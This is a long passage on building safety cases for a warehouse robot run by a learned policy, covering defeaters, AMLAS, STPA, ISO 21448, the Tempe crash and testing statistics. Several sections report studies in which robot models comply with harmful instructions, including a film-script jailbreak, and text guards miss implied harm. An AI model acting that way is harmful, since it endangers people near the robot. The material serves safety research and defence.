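A defeater is a recorded reason for doubting some part of the case. It may cast doubt on a claim. For example, G2 is false if a picker can crouch behind a tote that the robot is holding in front of its own scanner. It may also cast doubt on the evidence. Sn2 is weaker evidence if the engineer measured stopping distances with new brakes, because brakes wear. The most awkward defeaters concern the reasoning. Even if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, the arms could still strike someone who was already inside the zone when the robot started up. The fragment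 lacks a claim about the restart interlock, and a reader who checked only the evidence would never notice the omission.

Since its third version, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has included a way to record challenges to a safety case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "Dialectic" among the changes. *Dialectic Extension*, a documentation page for a GSN drawing tool, describes how it works. An assessor adds a counter goal, a claim that challenges an element of the case, and can back it with a counter solution. If the challenge succeeds, the assessor marks the element, or the link between two elements, as defeated.

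A defeater can begin as a vague worry that somebody then has to investigate, such as "the robot might hide people from its own scanner". Suppose an engineer moves the arms to every shelf height with the largest tote and finds a blind strip at the lowest shelf. The worry is now a specific counter goal supported by measurements, and it defeats G2 and everything above it, including G1. The builder might add a second scanner at the opposite corner and repeat the measurements. If the blind strip is gone, the assessor closes the defeater but keeps it in the record, because the next person to move a scanner needs to know why it was put there.

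An assessor of a finished safety case should read the defeaters before the evidence. An empty list usually means that nobody looked for any. For each open defeater, the assessor asks whether the builder can answer it with evidence, narrow the claim (by banning the lowest shelf, for example), or justify accepting the remaining risk.

The amount of testing needed to answer defeaters depends heavily on what the safety case rests on. A safety scanner measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, so tests with a dark, poorly reflecting test piece can settle doubts about many kinds of clothing. With a learned policy, trials with someone in a wheelchair provide little evidence about how the robot will behave around someone carrying a ladder.

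### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a GSN pattern for the engineer to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method mainly addresses supervised learning and traditional networks, not generative models. AMLAS is therefore a poor fit for a VLA, but applying it to a policy with no written requirement about people is still useful because it shows exactly which parts of the safety case are missing.

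Stage 1, scoping, allocates some of the whole system's safety requirements to the learned component. The pattern explicitly assumes that the wider safety process found the right requirements. If nobody analysing the tote robot thought of a picker leaning into a shelf, the policy gets no requirement about it, and the other five stages can still succeed. Hawkins and colleagues also let engineers set less demanding requirements for the learned component when a non-learned one provides redundancy. The builder could therefore assign every requirement about people to the scanner and none to the policy. Alternatively, the builder could give the policy the requirement that the arms must not strike anyone.

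Stage 2 turns such requirements into measurable properties of the model, and the tote robot's policy can't get past this stage. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stage with a network that detects stop signs. They set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs a car meets in that distance to get a maximum miss rate per sign. Because the camera sees each sign in many frames, they can then require correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres, and finally a minimum of 0.90 on a standard accuracy score. The tote robot's policy has no detections to count because it outputs movements, and whether a movement is safe depends on where the person is and what the arm does next.

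*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in adapting AMLAS to policies learned by reward. Its solution is to judge whole sequences of movements. In its example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and stay within a limit on collisions with an obstacle. These requirements were easy to write because the vehicle has 16 range sensors dedicated to obstacles, which in effect build the concept of an obstacle into the policy's inputs. The tote robot's policy receives camera images in which nobody has marked the people. An engineer could still require the tool to slow to 0.25 m/s whenever someone is within a metre, but that requirement played no part in training, so it can only serve as a test criterion.

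Stage 3 checks the data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues want samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, each at three or four levels, which makes up to 1,728 combinations. For the tote robot, the engineer would add posture, clothing, height and how much of the person a shelf hides, and the demonstrations would contain no samples of any combination. They could still pass all four checks as data about totes. For policies learned from reward, Imrie and colleagues replace the datasets with a training plan, which may include a simulator that generates the situations. A simulator without people is incomplete in the same way as the demonstrations.

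In Stage 4, developers record their choices and compare candidate models on test data. Candidate stop-sign detectors differ in how many signs they miss and how many they report that aren't there, so the developers can choose a trade-off. But two tote-handling policies that behave differently only near people get the same score, so the developers can't use it to choose between them.

In Stage 5, a separate team verifies the chosen model using data the developers never saw, with hard cases deliberately overrepresented. The team may also attempt a mathematical proof. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such proofs can have little bearing on real conditions. For example, knowing that a network's output is stable while pixel values change by less than 0.06 is little help in judging how it will perform in rain. The team verifying the tote robot could put dummies in the aisle, but without a requirement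 from Stage 2 it has no threshold for a pass. A proof would need a mathematical definition, which nobody has, of which images contain a person.

Stage 6 covers installation, integration tests and monitoring. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose developers had to return to the hazard analysis after deployment revealed a hazard nobody had identified at the design stage. Developers also have to log the model's erroneous outputs. The tote policy's output doesn't mark a movement towards a person as an error, so a separate device has to record where the person was, and even a builder who wanted to rely on the policy alone would need a person detector to check whether it works.

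### What UL 4600 adds

AMLAS covers one component, whereas UL 4600 covers the whole system over its whole life. UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly with driverless road vehicles in mind. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of that case, but sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. It also gives long lists of topics for the case to address, including pitfalls that have undermined earlier safety cases. Many of these topics concern roads, so a robot builder has to write the equivalents for shelves and aisles.

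Two of its ideas transfer well. One is the starting assumption that no driver is on board to notice a fault and take over, so the safety case may not implicitly rely on one. The tote robot's builder should likewise not count on a picker jumping out of the way.

The other idea is the safety performance indicator, an in-service measurement with a threshold tied to a particular claim. For G3, the robot could log its stopping distance at every protective stop. If any distance exceeds the figure behind Sn2, the claim has failed, whether or not anyone was close enough to be hurt. With 2 million entries a year across the fleet, the logs would reveal worn brakes long before an injury did.

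### Resting the case on the policy

The most ambitious top claim is that the policy itself behaves safely. To support it, the builder has to show that, across the validated envelope, the policy's movements injure people who are present no more often than the stated limit allows. Evidence could come from trials with dummies, simulated people, training that penalises dangerous movements, and studies of whether the network's internal representation of a person controls what the arm does. The builder of a policy trained in empty aisles starts without any of this evidence.

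One view is that safety should be a training objective from the beginning, much as chatbot developers use human feedback and written principles, so that the model's internal representations and decisions take account of harm. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this view and rejects it. The best argument for it is that harm often depends on meaning. Tilting a kettle is the same movement over a mug and over a child's hand, as Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue*, although he draws the opposite conclusion. A protective layer that handles only distances and speeds cannot distinguish the two, but a policy that had really learned what scalding is could do so, and could also cope with thousands of situations that nobody thought to list.

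This is a serious argument for learned safety, but it doesn't show that a safety case can rest on learned safety. Barez, a researcher at Oxford, describes experiments in which AI-controlled robots refused commands such as "hit that person" but complied when he and his colleagues presented a harmful request as dialogue for a film script. One robot dog picked out crowds as good places for an explosive device. A robot that takes no free-form instructions avoids that weakness, but the experiments show how training can produce refusals without reliably limiting behaviour.

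Tölle and colleagues argue that imitating safe demonstrations does not guarantee safety, and that a policy would need unsafe demonstrations as well to learn the difference from data. Simulation weakens this second objection, because a simulated person can be hit any number of times. SafeVLA trained its policy in simulation but, as Tölle and colleagues note, also evaluated it there. Even with a penalty for unsafe behaviour during training, the policy is not guaranteed to behave safely in use.

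One plausible situation outside the tested range would defeat the top claim, and so would retraining. The tote robot could reasonably use avoidance learned by its policy to trigger the protective stop less often, but the safety case should hold without that avoidance.

### Resting the case on independent protection

The strategy in the GSN fragment is to keep people safe whatever the policy commands. The builder has to show that the protection detects people in time, that it acts in time, and that the policy cannot interfere with it. Most of the evidence is ordinary machine-safety evidence, such as failure-rate calculations and stopping measurements.

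In one especially valuable test, an engineer replaces the policy with a program that commands the worst movements anyone can devise, such as moving at full speed towards a dummy or holding a tote in front of the scanner. If the arms still stop in time, the result also applies to every later version of the policy, provided the engineer found the worst commands. The scanner does not need to recognise a person, because it stops the robot for anything that enters the zone.

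Barez argues in general terms for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, including a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Tölle and colleagues propose a filter that adjusts the policy's commands before they reach the motors. Their mathematical guarantee depends on someone being able to write the constraints as formulas in advance. In the pick-and-place experiments, the constraints concerned the table and obstacles such as a cardboard box, and the researchers marked the objects' boundaries themselves to make them reliable. People move around, so their boundaries can't be marked in advance. A fixed zone around the robot needs only a scanner, but a zone that follows each person, as Barez suggests, needs a system that can find people.

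Other defeaters come from hazards that stopping the robot doesn't remove, such as the overhanging tote or a stopped arm that traps someone against a shelf. These hazards need their own claims, and a builder whose whole case is "the robot stops" will miss them.

Independent protection also reduces the time a robot can work, depending on how often people come near. If each of the 4 entries an hour stops the tote robot for a minute, it loses about 4 of its 60 hourly placements, which a warehouse can probably accept. In a small kitchen someone is nearly always within reach, so a robot with the same protection would hardly move. Protection that keeps the robot's arms out of the space around people also prevents it from handing someone a cup.

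### Resting the case on a learned person detector

A separate network that detects people can reduce unnecessary stops. A scanner stops the robot for any object, but with this network the robot can carry on near a parked pallet and slow down only for a person. The top claim then depends on machine learning again, but on a part that is much easier to assure. Engineers can label images of people, write a requirement for finding them, and count the misses, so they can carry out the AMLAS stages that stalled for the policy. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents such a safety case for a network that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking. It follows the AMLAS process, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence.

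The builder must show that the detector misses people rarely enough, everywhere in the validated envelope, to meet the required performance level. Hawkins and colleagues give an example requirement that a detector identify people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If the other 7% were all missed people, and each entry depended on a single image, the tote fleet would miss 140,000 entries a year, whereas PL d allows one missed entry every two years.

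Combining several images helps. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that takes a majority vote over consecutive frames. If a detector missed a person in 20% of frames and the misses were independent, a vote over 15 frames would cut the miss rate to about 0.4%. But misses are rarely independent, because a person half hidden behind a tote is half hidden in all 15 frames. The vote also takes half a second at 30 frames a second, during which the tool moves 50 cm.

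NVIDIA's forklift example rests on this foundation, but the company's public position is more cautious. In a talk reported by ZDNet Korea, NVIDIA vice-president Riccardo Mariani said that functional safety alone is too narrow for robots controlled by generative AI. He called for redundancy, diversity and safety monitoring, with a substitute system ready to take over. He also said that AI should not be used in a system unless someone has demonstrated that it improves performance or reduces cost. By that test, a builder should first check whether an ordinary scanner would be enough.

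The evidence for a detector's reliability no longer holds if the detector encounters people unlike those in its data, such as someone in a reflective thermal suit. Less obviously, if the detector and the policy were built from the same pretrained model, they may share weaknesses, so the policy may ignore the same people the detector misses.

### Combining the foundations

Kim and colleagues argue that none of these approaches is enough alone for robots working in open-ended settings. They divide safety into three parts. Action safety concerns physical constraints, such as avoiding collisions. Decision safety concerns whether a plan makes sense in context, and their example of failure is a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety concerns whether people find the robot predictable and trust it to the right degree. A collision filter cannot recognise that handing over a knife is dangerous,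 and a model that can may be too slow to prevent a collision.

They therefore propose modular guardrails, separate safety components that the policy cannot bypass. Monitors assess risk, a "decision gate" approves or rejects plans, and an "action gate" constrains the commands that reach the motors. In one of their scenarios, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. The monitor sets the action gate's minimum distance to 1.0 m because the pan is hot, and the robot carries it round to a safer spot. If collision were the only risk, 0.3 m would be enough. A simple rule against hot objects near children would instead make the robot freeze with the pan in its hand.

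This is the best answer to the argument from meaning, because it uses a model's knowledge of heat and knives without leaving the final check to that model. But it is supported by reasoned scenarios, not failure rates. Kim and colleagues concede that guardrails built from foundation models may share training data with the models they check and so fail in the same cases. They also claim that layered guardrails are necessary for open-ended settings, and a warehouse aisle with one task and a stable workforce is not such a setting.

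For the tote robot, independent protection is the sensible basis for G1 because entries are infrequent, the robot can work from a fixed protective zone, and the policy can change without invalidating the stopping tests. The overhanging tote needs a separate claim at the decision level, perhaps supported by a camera check after each placement. A learned detector would be worth the extra evidence it requires only if the stops became too disruptive. All of this depends on A1, the assumption that the hazard analysis is complete, which is hard to defend when nobody specified the policy's movements and the training data contained no people.

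## Finding hazards the training data did not contain

The tote robot's safety case assumes that the hazard analysis found every way in which the arms can strike someone. A learned policy makes this assumption harder to check, because nothing in its output marks a situation as new. Hand-written control software usually has a default branch that stops the machine when no rule matches. A neural network computes a movement from whatever image it receives, and the movement depends on which training images the new one resembles. When a picker's forearm reaches across the shelf, the closest match might be an empty shelf with a strip of brown cardboard on it, and the arm then moves as the operator moved it there. (A runtime monitor can flag unfamiliar images, but somebody has to add one.)

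*RedVLA* (2026) reports a test of this on real robot arms controlled by π0 and π0.5. The arms completed three ordinary pick-and-place tasks more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added a hazardous object or obstacles to the scenes, unsafe contact followed in more than 80% of trials. They ran only 10 trials per task and chose the additions to cause trouble, so the result does not estimate how often accidents would happen in normal use. But the policies mostly continued the task as if the scene had not changed.

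### How small errors grow

A policy can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes how a small error takes the policy to a state that nobody demonstrated, where it makes a larger error, which leads to states even further from the demonstrations.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task has H steps, and at each step the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake. If that mistake comes at step t, it spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

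$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\le \varepsilon H^2$$

At most H steps can go wrong, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as min{H, εH²}, up to a constant.

The tote robot takes a minute over each placement. If its policy chooses a movement 10 times a second, H is 600. With an ε of 1 in 100,000, about one placement in 167 contains a mistake, or about one every three hours. If the policy always recovered at the next step, it would lose 0.006 steps per placement on average. If it never recovered, it would lose 1.8, 300 times as many. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple the loss without recovery.

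*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that nobody can improve on the H² bound for behaviour cloning in general. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for continuous actions, such as setting joint angles, the error can grow exponentially with H in some tasks, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent this. These are worst cases, and errors build up less in many real tasks. For example, a tote that meets the shelf slightly crooked may straighten as the arm pushes it in.

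*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) lists remedies that developers use in practice. They can disturb the robot while recording, so that the operator demonstrates recoveries, or use DAgger, in which an expert supplies the right movement for situations that the policy itself has reached. DAgger replaces H² in the bound with μH, according to *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), but μ, which reflects how much harm a single wrong movement can do even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, can be arbitrarily large. Crushing a hand does far more harm than nudging a tote 2 cm out of place, and no later correction can undo the injury.

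Neither remedy adds people to the data. If developers run DAgger in an empty aisle, the expert corrects only the mistakes the policy makes there. The bound does not cover people either, because ε describes situations the demonstrator would have met. When a picker walks in, the robot faces a situation that was never demonstrated, even if the policy has made no mistake, so even a tiny ε gives no assurance about the robot's next movement.

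### Cues that work only in the training data

A policy can also behave correctly near a hazard for the wrong reason. Suppose the operators slowed the arms whenever a forklift crossed the end of the aisle, and every forklift in the warehouse projects a blue warning spot onto the floor. A policy that slows down for the spot matches the demonstrations just as well as one that slows down for the forklift, and the spot is easier to detect in an image. The policy could pass every test in that warehouse while the lamps worked, then fail to slow down for a forklift with a broken lamp.

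The robot's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. At 10 commands a second, each command is nearly identical to the last, so a policy that receives its previous movements as input can match the operator closely by continuing its current motion. It would then do worst when the robot has to change its motion suddenly.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help, because the forklift and its lamp still appear together. An engineer has to separate them, for example by driving a forklift past with its lamp off and then shining the lamp with no forklift there. Planning that test requires someone to have already identified forklifts as a hazard.

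### Listing hazards from the task and the site

A dataset contains only what happened during recording, and the people who recorded it had good reasons to keep hazards out. The search for hazards therefore has to start from the robot's task and the place where it will work. This mattered less for older robots. Alexander Robey, quoted in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says that shutting down at predefined limits was often enough because engineers could anticipate most of the risks.

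An analyst can look for hazards by going through the task in time order. *SafeStage* (2026), a test suite for robot manipulation, separates hazards that exist before the robot moves, those that arise during the movement, and those that remain afterwards. For the tote robot, a picker may already be kneeling at the shelf when a placement begins, the arms may swing into someone during it, and the tote may be left overhanging the edge afterwards. An analyst who watches only the moving arms will probably miss the kneeling picker and the overhanging tote.

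The analyst then asks what could change at each stage. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot carrying a hot drink to set out five sources of change, which apply well to a warehouse too. The surroundings can change, as when a picker leans a ladder against the shelf. The robot's history can matter, as when a new order arrives while the arms still hold a tote. A command can be wrong, such as one that sends the robot into an aisle closed for cleaning. A component can fail, and a knocked camera, for example, might make the arms place every tote 4 cm too far out. The physics can also differ from what the engineers expected, as when a wet floor lengthens the base's stopping distance.

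Some hazards arise from how objects are connected, so they won't appear in a list of objects. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a household robot has to move a lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp, but moving it pulls the pitcher over the edge. In a warehouse, a strip of shrink-wrap trailing from a tote might snag a picker's trolley. Pickers, cleaners and night-shift workers are likely to know about such hazards, so the analyst should interview them and read the site's record of near misses.

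### Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives an analyst a systematic way to look for hazards that brainstorming misses. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based it on the view that many accidents happen without any component breaking, because part of the system gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give a needed one.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. For the tote robot, the main loss is an injury. The conditions include the arms moving while someone is within reach and a tote resting where it can fall.

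The next step is to draw a diagram showing what each person or system controls and what information it uses. The warehouse software assigns totes to the robot. The policy commands the arms and the base, using camera images. The safety controller can stop both, using the scanner. A picker can press reset after a stop, and a supervisor can change the size of the protective zone. The diagram already shows that the warehouse software gets no information about where people are, so it may keep sending the robot to the busiest aisle.

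The analyst then considers four ways each command could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for one command from the policy and one from the safety controller.

| How the command is unsafe | Policy: extend the arms to the shelf | Safety controller: protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The arms stay back and leave a tote half on the shelf | Someone enters the zone and the robot keeps moving |
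| Given when it causes a hazard | The arms extend while a picker leans into the shelf | The arms stop while pressing a picker against the shelf |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The arms extend while the base is still turning | The stop comes after the person is within reach |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The arms go on pushing and force a tote off the far side | The stop ends while someone is still in the zone |

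The last step is to ask how each entry could happen. A stop might end too soon because a picker has crouched below the scanner's measuring height and a colleague, seeing an apparently empty aisle, presses reset. Both people acted reasonably and the scanner, controller and button all worked, so a calculation of component failure rates would not reveal this scenario.

STPA normally traces an unsafe command to an error in the controller's model of the situation. In hand-written software, that model consists of variables an engineer can inspect, such as "zone occupied". The tote policy has no such variable, so the analyst cannot list the errors that would lead it to extend the arms. The safest approach is to assume that the policy may issue any command at any time, and then look for another controller with the information and authority to prevent harm. The policy's column in the table then becomes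 a list of requirements for the rest of the robot. For instance, an arm must not extend unless the base has stopped, which the safety controller can enforce.

The method does not estimate how likely any scenario is. It also depends on the diagram being complete. If the analyst forgets that cleaners work in the aisle at 5 a.m. and move the robot by hand, the analysis will leave out everything they do.

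### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, covers harm from systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. A robot builder can use the same scheme directly to sort a long list of scenarios.

| Area | Scenario | Example for the tote robot |
|---|---|---|
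| 1 | Known, safe | A picker walks upright into the zone, and tests have shown that the arms stop in time |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | A picker crouches below the scanner's measuring height |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Pressing reset while someone crouches, until an analyst thought of it |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | A visitor on crutches, whom nobody considered but for whom the arms would stop in time |

Nobody can give a current example of an unknown hazardous scenario (area 3), because describing it makes it a known hazardous scenario (area 2). Engineers then add protection and test it, which moves the scenario to area 1, the known scenarios that are not hazardous. The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable.

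"Known" here means known to the people responsible for the system. The crouching picker is a known scenario even though the policy was never trained on an image of one. A scenario can also be in the training recordings and still be unknown, because nobody on the team has noticed it.

### The Tempe crash

People can know about a hazard and still not provide for it. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. An experimental driving system was controlling the car, with one operator on board to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

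The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary.

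The system predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it required harder braking than the software allowed. The software suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms, and then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

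According to the NTSB, the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This slightly overstates the gap, because the software could predict a path across the road for someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. But it had no built-in assumption that people cross there, and it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

Uber's staff knew that people crossed roads in this way. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met such pedestrians, and their training covered such crossings. The test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. At the site, the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and four signs prohibited crossing, which suggests that somebody expected people to try. Under ISO 21448, the scenario belonged in area 2, and discovering it did not require more driving.

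Unlike the tote robot, the car had separate modules for detection and prediction, and a category for pedestrians. Even so, the people in charge of it could have written down the hazard and found that nothing in the design dealt with it reliably. They had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during autonomous driving to avoid radar interference. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

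### Auditing the data for each hazard

Once the hazards are listed, the auditor can compare them with the demonstrations. For each hazard, the auditor needs to know how many recordings contain it, whether the policy's cameras captured it, and what the operator did. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *HazardArena*, a test suite for VLAs, that standard robot datasets consist mainly of successful task runs, so the auditor should expect few examples of an operator holding back.

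Suppose the tote robot's developers recorded 5,000 one-minute demonstrations. Sampling one image per second gives 300,000 images, which an ordinary person detector can screen in about a day. The detector needs no safety rating for this job, but reviewers should check a random sample of the images in which it found nobody, to estimate how often it misses people.

If totes ended up overhanging the shelf in 12 demonstrations and the operator pushed them back in only 9, the other 3 have trained the policy to treat an overhanging tote as an acceptable way to finish. The developers can easily delete those 3. But if the demonstrations contain no examples of a hazard, the developers have no basis for predicting what the policy will do, and must either collect new evidence or prevent the harm in some other way.

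### Estimating how much remains unseen

Area 3 never empties completely, but an engineer can estimate how often something new still turns up. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the warehouse company logs n encounters between people and robots and sorts them into types, such as "upright picker with trolley" or "person kneeling at the lowest shelf". If N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once in the log, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is

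$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

To see why, suppose we remove one encounter from the log. Its type would be missing from the remaining encounters only if it had occurred exactly once. That is true of N₁ of the n encounters, so N₁/n estimates how often a new encounter will be of a type not already in the log.

With 2,000 logged encounters and 14 types seen once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new type is 14/2,000, or 0.7%. At 4 encounters an hour, a robot meets a new type about every 36 operating hours. With all 100 robots running, the fleet meets one about every 21 minutes at first, and less often as the log grows. If the count of 14 varies by chance as such counts usually do, anything from about 0.3% to 1.1% is plausible.

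The formula assumes that encounters are independent draws from unchanging conditions, but conditions in warehouses change all the time. Temporary workers arrive before Christmas, the company starts stocking ladders, and pickers get bolder as they become used to the robots. Repeated encounters with the same person also distort the count. If one visitor in a wheelchair passes a robot 20 times in an afternoon, the log records 20 encounters of that type, which hides the uncertainty that a single encounter would have indicated. Counting each person once per shift reduces this problem.

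The estimate also depends on how finely the engineer divides the types, ranging from 100% if every encounter counts as its own type to 0% if the only type is "person". The engineer should therefore fix the types before looking at the log, and base them on whatever could defeat the protection, such as a person's height above the floor, speed of approach, or position behind an obstacle. Jacket colour, for example, matters if the protection relies on a camera, but much less if it relies on a laser scanner.

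Two further limits are more serious for a safety case. First, if the scanner triggers the log, the log omits the people the scanner misses, and those encounters matter most. An independent overhead camera would help. Second, the estimate covers all encounters of new types, most of which will be harmless, and the formula does not give the fraction that are dangerous. If it were 1 in 100, the fleet would have about 140 dangerous encounters a year at the initial rate. When N₁ reaches zero, the estimate is also zero, which is too optimistic, and the confidence bounds for failure-free trials are then a better tool.

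### Whether robot models act on hazards they can name

A model's broad knowledge of the world may not make up for gaps in the hazard list. Recent tests show that a model can identify a hazard correctly and still carry out the dangerous task.

In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) put GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, in control of a small robot arm. The model received camera images and returned one movement at a time. Grover ran three household instructions 5 times each, all of which would have put a harmful item within reach of a child or a pet. The model attempted all 15 trials without refusing. It completed 4 and failed the other 11 because it had trouble handling the objects.

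Grover then gave the same model the starting images from each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 and named the harm every time, and it accepted all 15 harmless control instructions. During the robot trials, the harm appeared in the logs for only 3 of 464 calls to the model. The logs contained 44 cautious sentences, and 42 were about the arm's own motion.

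The model probably did not refuse while acting because the control program prompted it only for the next movement towards the goal and let it decline only goals that could not be achieved. Grover did not vary the program, so this remains a hypothesis. With 15 trials per condition, the 95% intervals are 0 to 20% for refusals while acting and 80 to 100% when asked. The study covers one model, one arm and commonly known hazards, and Grover did not test asking the question in a live control loop.

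A larger test supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 the company Robocurve published RoboHarm, which tested three models on real robot arms, giving each model five dangerous instructions 20 times each. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 20 of its 100 trials, GPT-6 Astra refused 2 and Ai2's MolmoAct2 refused none. All of Claude's refusals came on the one task whose wording named a violent act. That task was also the only one with a human-like target, so we can't tell from this test whether the wording or the target led to the refusals. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* adds that each task had a single fixed wording and that MolmoAct2 has no way to refuse in language. MolmoAct2 completed only 6 trials, but this was because it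 lacked skill.

A robot's low completion rate on hazardous tasks can easily be mistaken for caution, so Chen and colleagues designed HazardArena to distinguish the two. It pairs each hazardous task with safe ones that need the same movements, and records whether the robot approaches the task, reaches the point just before harm, and completes it. In the hazardous version of one simulated task, a VLA called NORA reached the point just before harm much more often than another, VLA-Adapter (62% against 46%), but would have looked safer on completions alone because it completed the task slightly less often (34% against 36%).

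After training on safe demonstrations only, π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the matched hazardous ones on a real arm, with 100 trials per condition. Chen and colleagues then added automatically generated examples of the robot backing away from hazardous tasks. Hazardous completions fell to 0.4%, while safe ones rose slightly, to 47.4%. This shows that training can change how a policy responds to hazards someone has listed. In simulation, however, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and hazardous versions looked alike, so the policy may have learned surface cues, like the blue spot on the warehouse floor.

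Harm that an instruction only implies is harder still to find. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) added reasons to the instructions for five ordinary kitchen tasks in simulation. Some reasons were harmless, and others implied a harmful purpose, stated it as fact or announced it bluntly. π0.5 completed 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and between 95.4% and 96.6% at the three harmful levels, with 175 runs for each kind of reason. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, even when the reason was harmless, so its failures don't indicate caution.

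Karne and Balaji also tested text guards, separate models that flag harmful instructions. The guards flagged at least 92% of blunt instructions but at most 6% of those that implied harm, although human annotators recognised the intent in 82% of the latter. Stricter settings helped, but for most guards, stopping more than half of the implied-harm runs meant also flagging about 10% of harmless instructions. Linear probes of the networks' internal activity separated harmful from harmless instructions almost perfectly before robot training and noticeably less well after it. Part of that signal may be vocabulary, since a simple word count did nearly as well as the probes on the original models.

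The tote robot takes no free-form instructions, so nobody can give it a request with a hidden purpose. Its hazards come from people's bodies and positions, which these tests barely cover. Some newer test suites are more relevant. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes simulated tasks beside a human stand-in and around hands that hold objects, and *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026), a dataset on preventing injury to people, covers thirteen robot models. The paired design from HazardArena would also work in the aisle. An engineer could run the same placement twice, once with a dummy's arm resting on the shelf, and compare the policy's commanded movements. If the two sets match, the policy is not responding to the arm.

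Grover's result also suggests that general-purpose models could help analysts write the hazard list. An analyst can show such a model photographs of the aisle at different times of day, ask what could hurt somebody there, and add each plausible answer to the list for a person to check. Nobody knows which hazards the model will omit, so a short answer is no reason to stop looking.

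## How much testing can show

Suppose engineers send a dummy into the tote robot's zone 50 times, and the arms stop in time every time. A robot that fails to stop in time on one entry in 30 would still pass this test about 18% of the time. Across the fleet's 2 million entries a year, that failure rate would mean nearly 67,000 failed stops.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, so results from testing and use matter more. That makes it worth working out exactly how much assurance a failure-free record can support.

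### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent, the probability that n trials in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

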